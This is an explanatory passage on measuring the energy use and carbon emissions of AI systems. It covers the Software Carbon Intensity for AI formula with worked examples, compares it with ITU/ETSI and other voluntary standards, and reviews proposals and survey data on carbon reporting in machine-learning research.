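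## Software Carbon Intensity for AI and the other voluntary standards

The AI Act requires developers to document a model's energy use but leaves them to choose how to measure it. Several industry groups and standards bodies have published methods that companies can adopt voluntarily. One is Software Carbon Intensity for AI (SCI for AI), from the Green Software Foundation, whose steering members include Google, Microsoft and Siemens. It measures greenhouse-gas emissions per unit of work, such as a token or an image, rather than total emissions.

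The Green Software Foundation built Software Carbon Intensity for AI on its specification for software in general, which became the international standard ISO/IEC 21031 in March 2024. More than 20 organisations took part in the workshops for the AI version, according to the Foundation's *How do you measure AI's carbon footprint?*, and the Foundation ratified that version in December 2025. The Foundation planned to submit it to ISO in the second quarter of 2026, according to the timeline in its *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*.

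### The formula and an example

The general method comes from the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*. The score is

SCI = (E·I + M) / R

where E is the energy used in kWh, I the carbon intensity of the local grid, M a share of the hardware's embodied emissions, and R the number of functional units. E covers all the hardware a company has reserved, including machines that sit idle, and should include cooling and other data-centre overhead. The hardware share is

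M = TE · (time reserved / expected lifespan) · (resources reserved / total resources)

where TE is the embodied emissions of the whole machine. A company that reserves two of a server's eight chips therefore counts a quarter of the server's embodied emissions for that time.

Suppose a company reserves a whole server with eight H100 chips for one hour to run a language model. The server draws 5 kW on average in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2, so E is 6 kWh. The Allen Institute's researchers assumed 3,700 kg of embodied emissions for such a server and a life of four years, or 35,040 hours, which makes M about 106 grams. If the server processes 6 million tokens in that hour on a grid that emits 350 grams per kWh, the score is

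(6 × 350 + 106) / 6,000,000 ≈ 0.00037 grams per token,

or 0.37 grams per thousand tokens. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) gives approximate grid intensities for three countries, and the same server would have a very different score in each.

| | Sweden | Germany | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid intensity (g/kWh) | 20 | 350 | 700 |
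| Emissions from electricity (g) | 120 | 2,100 | 4,200 |
| Embodied emissions (g) | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Score per thousand tokens (g) | 0.038 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Share from hardware | 47% | 5% | 2% |

Unused capacity makes the score worse. If the German server spent a second hour idle at 2 kW, the company would have to add 2.4 kWh and another 106 grams for the hardware, raising the score by 43% to 0.53 grams.

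The specification excludes carbon offsets, renewable energy certificates and power purchase agreements (long-term contracts with a power plant), so buying clean power doesn't change the score. A data centre must use the local grid's carbon intensity unless its supply isn't connected to a larger grid. The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Assembly Report* (2025), which records the workshops, says that participants wanted the score to reward engineering changes, such as using smaller models or running jobs when electricity is cleaner, rather than the purchase of offsets.

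The exclusion makes sense for comparing models, since a certificate doesn't make a model more efficient. But the score depends heavily on location, and in the example it is 19 times as high in Poland as in Sweden. A customer choosing a model needs to see E separately, and the Foundation recommends that providers report both energy and carbon.

### Separate scores for providers and consumers

SCI for AI has a provider score for building a model and a consumer score for using it. The provider score covers scoping, data collection, synthetic data generation, training and evaluation. The consumer score covers inference and the systems around it, such as storage and monitoring. The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* explains that providers and consumers each get a score for the emissions they can influence.

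The split also lets a company calculate its consumer score without guessing how many answers a model will eventually give. The 2025 workshops had favoured treating the emissions from developing a model as embodied emissions, like those from making a server, which would have required dividing them among that unknown number of answers. However, the consumer score alone doesn't show the full footprint of an answer.

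The functional unit for the consumer score is a token for language models, an image for image generators, a second of video for video generators and one execution of a workflow for agents. Providers choose a parameter, a training token or a FLOP as their unit.

Meta's Llama 3.2 1B shows how those three work. Meta reports location-based emissions of 107 tonnes for 370,000 chip-hours. With the server estimate used above, the hardware adds about 5 tonnes, for a total of 112. That is 0.09 grams per parameter, 12 grams per million training tokens, or 1.7 grams per 10^15 FLOP. Training on twice as much text at the same efficiency would have doubled emissions but left the scores per training token and per FLOP unchanged. Doubling the number of parameters instead would have left the scores per parameter and per FLOP unchanged.

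A provider can therefore choose a unit that hides the main reason its emissions are high. An algorithm that needed half the operations and half the energy would have the same score per FLOP, although the Foundation links that score to algorithmic as well as hardware efficiency. None of the three units accounts for the quality of the finished model.

Tokens are a similarly weak unit for users, because a model with low emissions per token may still emit more per task if it writes longer answers. A later article from the Green Software Foundation argues that the unit should shift from outputs to completed tasks as AI takes on whole workflows. The first worked example in software, described in the foundation's *Introducing GSF Reference Implementations*, already uses one user request as its unit. Each request triggers three calls to a language model, and the software adds up their emissions and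 shows the price alongside.

### Would two teams get the same score?

The workshop participants wanted the specification to give comparable scores when two teams assess the same system separately. The general specification makes that difficult because it allows several kinds of grid intensity, including the average for all power on the grid and the marginal intensity, which is the emissions from whichever plants supply extra demand. If gas plants at 400 grams per kWh supplied the extra demand in the Swedish example, the score would be 0.42 grams per thousand tokens instead of 0.038. Two teams could therefore follow the rules and still report scores that differ by a factor of 11.

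Embodied emissions are another source of disagreement because hardware makers rarely publish the data. The Foundation acknowledges both problems. It also notes that companies calculate their own scores and that nobody has to verify them.

The specification is more reliable for tracking one system over time. A company that changes its prompts or its model has to calculate the earlier score by the same method, so most errors in the assumptions affect both scores similarly. The Foundation presents its software example as a way to establish a baseline rather than a definitive measurement.

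### The other standards

The G7 overview of May 2026 lists five other documents from standards bodies. They differ in status, which matters to a company that wants to claim compliance, because a standard sets requirements while a technical report gives background for future standards.

The most complete of the five is a joint text from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and ETSI, a European standards body. ITU (2026) approved its version, L.1801, on 6 February. ETSI's equivalent, *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), was a final draft awaiting a vote in April.

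IEEE, the engineers' association, is developing a standard, P7100, that will include a way to separate the resources AI uses from those of other computing on shared machines. AFNOR, the French standards body, has issued Spec 2314, which also covers how companies should word their environmental claims. The remaining two are technical reports, TR 20226 from the international bodies ISO and IEC, and TR 18145 from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC.

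| Document | Status | Boundary | Functional unit | Training or inference | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCI for AI | Industry specification, ratified December 2025 | Provider and consumer stages, including hardware manufacture | Set for each type of system | Both, as separate scores | Greenhouse gases |
| ITU-T L.1801 / ETSI ES 204 135 | ITU: standard in force; ETSI: final draft in April 2026 | Full life cycle, or a stated part of it | Chosen by the assessor | Both, reported separately | Greenhouse gases; water, minerals and others optional |
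| IEEE P7100 | Draft | Full life cycle | – | Both | Energy, water, greenhouse gases, materials and e-waste, compute efficiency |
| ISO/IEC TR 20226 | Technical report, 2025 | Life cycle | – | Both | Overview of possible metrics |
| CEN/CLC TR 18145 | Technical report, 2025 | Life cycle | – | Both | Overview of methods |
| AFNOR Spec 2314 | French pre-standard | Full life cycle | – | Both | Life cycle assessment categories |

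The dashes mean that the G7 overview names no functional unit. The overview's entry for TR 20226 seems to contain a mistake. It limits the report to inference and lists accuracy and error rates among the things monitored, but the report's own contents list, in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (2025), covers the life cycle from inception onwards and includes sections on waste and rebound effects. The overview gives no scope for TR 18145, though the proposal for *Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence* promised a life cycle assessment of AI's development, deployment and use.

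The ITU and ETSI text requires more than SCI for AI. Assessors must report training separately from inference, test how sensitive the result is to their assumptions, and state whether they comply fully or partly. They must also divide a general model's training emissions among its uses, based on estimates of how many answers it and its derivatives will produce. This gives a fuller footprint for each answer, but the result depends on a guess about lifetime use that SCI for AI doesn't require.

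ETSI's functional unit is also more precise. Its example fixes the number of prompt tokens, generated tokens and "thinking" tokens, while SCI for AI counts all tokens together. Assessors should also specify the quality of the output, although an annex says this is hard for text, where quality could mean being readable, grammatical or free of invented facts. For images, ETSI's example uses bytes, while SCI for AI uses whole images. A company that compressed its images more would have higher emissions per byte but the same emissions per image.

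Another part of the text covers the consequences of using AI, whereas SCI for AI scores only the system itself. In one example, a company's programmers start using an AI tool, and the assessor considers how this changes the time they spend on testing, how long the finished code runs and what new products the company can offer. The assessor has to compare these effects with a credible account of how people worked before.

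### One training run, two totals

The two methods disagree most about purchased clean power. SCI for AI forbids market-based figures, while ETSI recommends them wherever they are known because they reflect the electricity a company has chosen. Where they are not known, ETSI falls back on the local grid average.

Llama 3.2 1B again makes the difference clear, since Meta reported its emissions both ways.

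| | SCI for AI | ITU and ETSI |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for training (tonnes) | 107 | 0 |
| Hardware manufacture (tonnes, estimated) | 5 | 5 |
| Total (tonnes) | 112 | 5 |

Both totals are for the same chips running for the same hours, but one is more than 20 times the other. Both methods require the assessor to disclose how they calculated the result, so a careful reader could find the cause of the difference, but not from a label that showed only the total.

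### What researchers should report

Scientific conferences could make disclosure routine by asking for it when authors submit papers. Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020) made an early proposal in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints*. They built software that tracks energy and emissions while an experiment runs, then produces a standard appendix for the paper. In their survey of existing papers, as summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020), 17 reported some measure of compute, one reported energy and none reported carbon.

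*Counting Carbon* noted in 2023 that NeurIPS and other conferences were adding compute information to their author checklists. It also found that carbon reporting still varied widely and suggested a formal standard, such as one from ISO.

A position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) goes further. Chiu (2026), in *Carbon Footprint Reporting Should Be Routine in ML Research*, proposes that papers give five metrics:

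- total energy in kWh
- carbon emissions
- the grid's carbon intensity
- the data centre's PUE
- the country or cloud region where the computation ran

Chiu's main argument is scientific rather than environmental. A paper that claims a more efficient method without reporting its energy use leaves out the evidence for that claim, because operation counts don't translate directly into energy. Conferences would introduce the metrics in three stages, first adding optional fields, then publishing statistics for all submissions, and finally expecting full reporting for large runs.

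*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) calls for emissions figures for all research, not only large runs. It suggests that AI researchers could avoid unnecessary emissions by planning experiments the way medical researchers plan clinical trials, where they calculate the smallest number of patients that will answer their question.

Chiu's five metrics would let readers check a carbon figure and recalculate it for another grid. But the list doesn't include the measurement boundary, so one paper could count only its graphics chips and another the whole server. It also omits whether the energy figure covers failed runs and tuning. Including them would increase Olmo 3's total GPU-hours more than fivefold.

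### Objections and replies

One objection is that reporting burdens small groups, which have little money and no staff for it. Chiu responds by accepting approximate figures and expecting full reports only for large runs. A rough estimate from chip-hours and rated power takes little work, but groups that use someone else's cluster may not know its PUE or even its location, so they depend on the operator for both.

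A second objection to approximate figures is that they look more exact than they are. *Towards Climate Awareness in NLP Research* (2022) reviews several automatic tools and warns researchers not to trust them blindly. Eimler, Erle and colleagues report in *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026) that CodeCarbon, the program behind AI Energy Score, usually underestimates total energy by about 20%, because it can't detect losses in the power supply or the energy used by cooling and attached devices. Without access to sensors, it assumes that a chip draws half its rated power.

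Chiu is right that an error of 20–30% doesn't matter when methods differ tenfold, but many papers claim much smaller improvements. A tool with a 20% error can support a claim of a 10% saving only if both tests ran on the same machine and the error affected them equally. The summary of sustainability metrics in the paper by Eimler and colleagues gives a carbon figure of 1.823·10^-6 kg for training one very small model. Four significant digits are false precision here, because the figure comes from a tool that the paper describes as a rough guide.

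Combining carbon and accuracy in one score adds further problems. Eimler and colleagues acknowledge that dividing emissions by accuracy rewards models that stop training too early. They suggest assuming instead that accuracy A rises with emissions t as A = 1 − e^(−kt), and reporting

k = −ln(1 − A) / t.

The paper omits the minus sign, and without it every score would be negative. Even with the sign corrected, a model that reaches 60% accuracy after emitting 0.1 kg gets a k of 9.2, four times the 2.3 for a model that reaches 90% after emitting 1 kg. Readers can make a better choice if they see accuracy and emissions separately.

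The remaining objection is that a reviewer who looked only at carbon could unfairly penalise researchers for a power grid they didn't choose. Chiu estimates that 1,000 GPU-hours cause 6 kg of emissions in Quebec and 195 kg in Australia. Chiu proposes that authors report energy alongside carbon and convert emissions to a common reference grid, so that groups that used the same energy would have the same converted figure. The conversion removes any reward for moving work to a cleaner grid, so papers would need to report actual emissions too.

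### How much researchers disclose

Chiu compares 1,000 papers from ICML 2025 with 100 from NeurIPS 2019.

| Share of papers reporting | NeurIPS 2019 | ICML 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 17% | 57.3% |
| Energy | 1% | 9.0% |
| Carbon | 0% | 5.9% |

The conference poster gives conflicting numbers for 2025. Its headline puts carbon reporting at 1.8%, but its chart and the text below it give 5.9%. The text gives 1.8% as the share of papers that report all three, while the chart gives 1.4%. The headline probably uses the wrong figure, but even at 5.9%, more than nine in ten papers don't report carbon. The samples also come from different conferences, so part of the change since 2019 may reflect differences between their authors.

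The rise in compute reporting is still useful, because readers can estimate energy use from the type of chip and how many hours it ran. They can't do this when a paper names only the chip, although such a paper may count as reporting compute.

Disclosure is lower in a field that mostly uses models built by others. Eimler and colleagues read all 396 papers from a 2025 conference on AI in education. Language models appeared in 257 of them. Only 85 papers gave any information on computational cost, even counting those that gave just a running time or a type of hardware. Fifty-seven papers mentioned sustainability, some only in a passing remark about a possible drawback.

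In *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models*, Castaño (2023) analysed 1,417 models and found that the proportion with reported emissions had stopped growing, while the reported footprints had fallen slightly over two years. That fall is weak evidence of cleaner training, because developers choose whether to report, and those with large footprints have less reason to.

Many of the education researchers couldn't have measured their energy use, because they most often used OpenAI's models. They could still have reported the exact model and the number of input and output tokens. Readers could then estimate the energy once OpenAI or an outside group published a reliable figure for energy per token.
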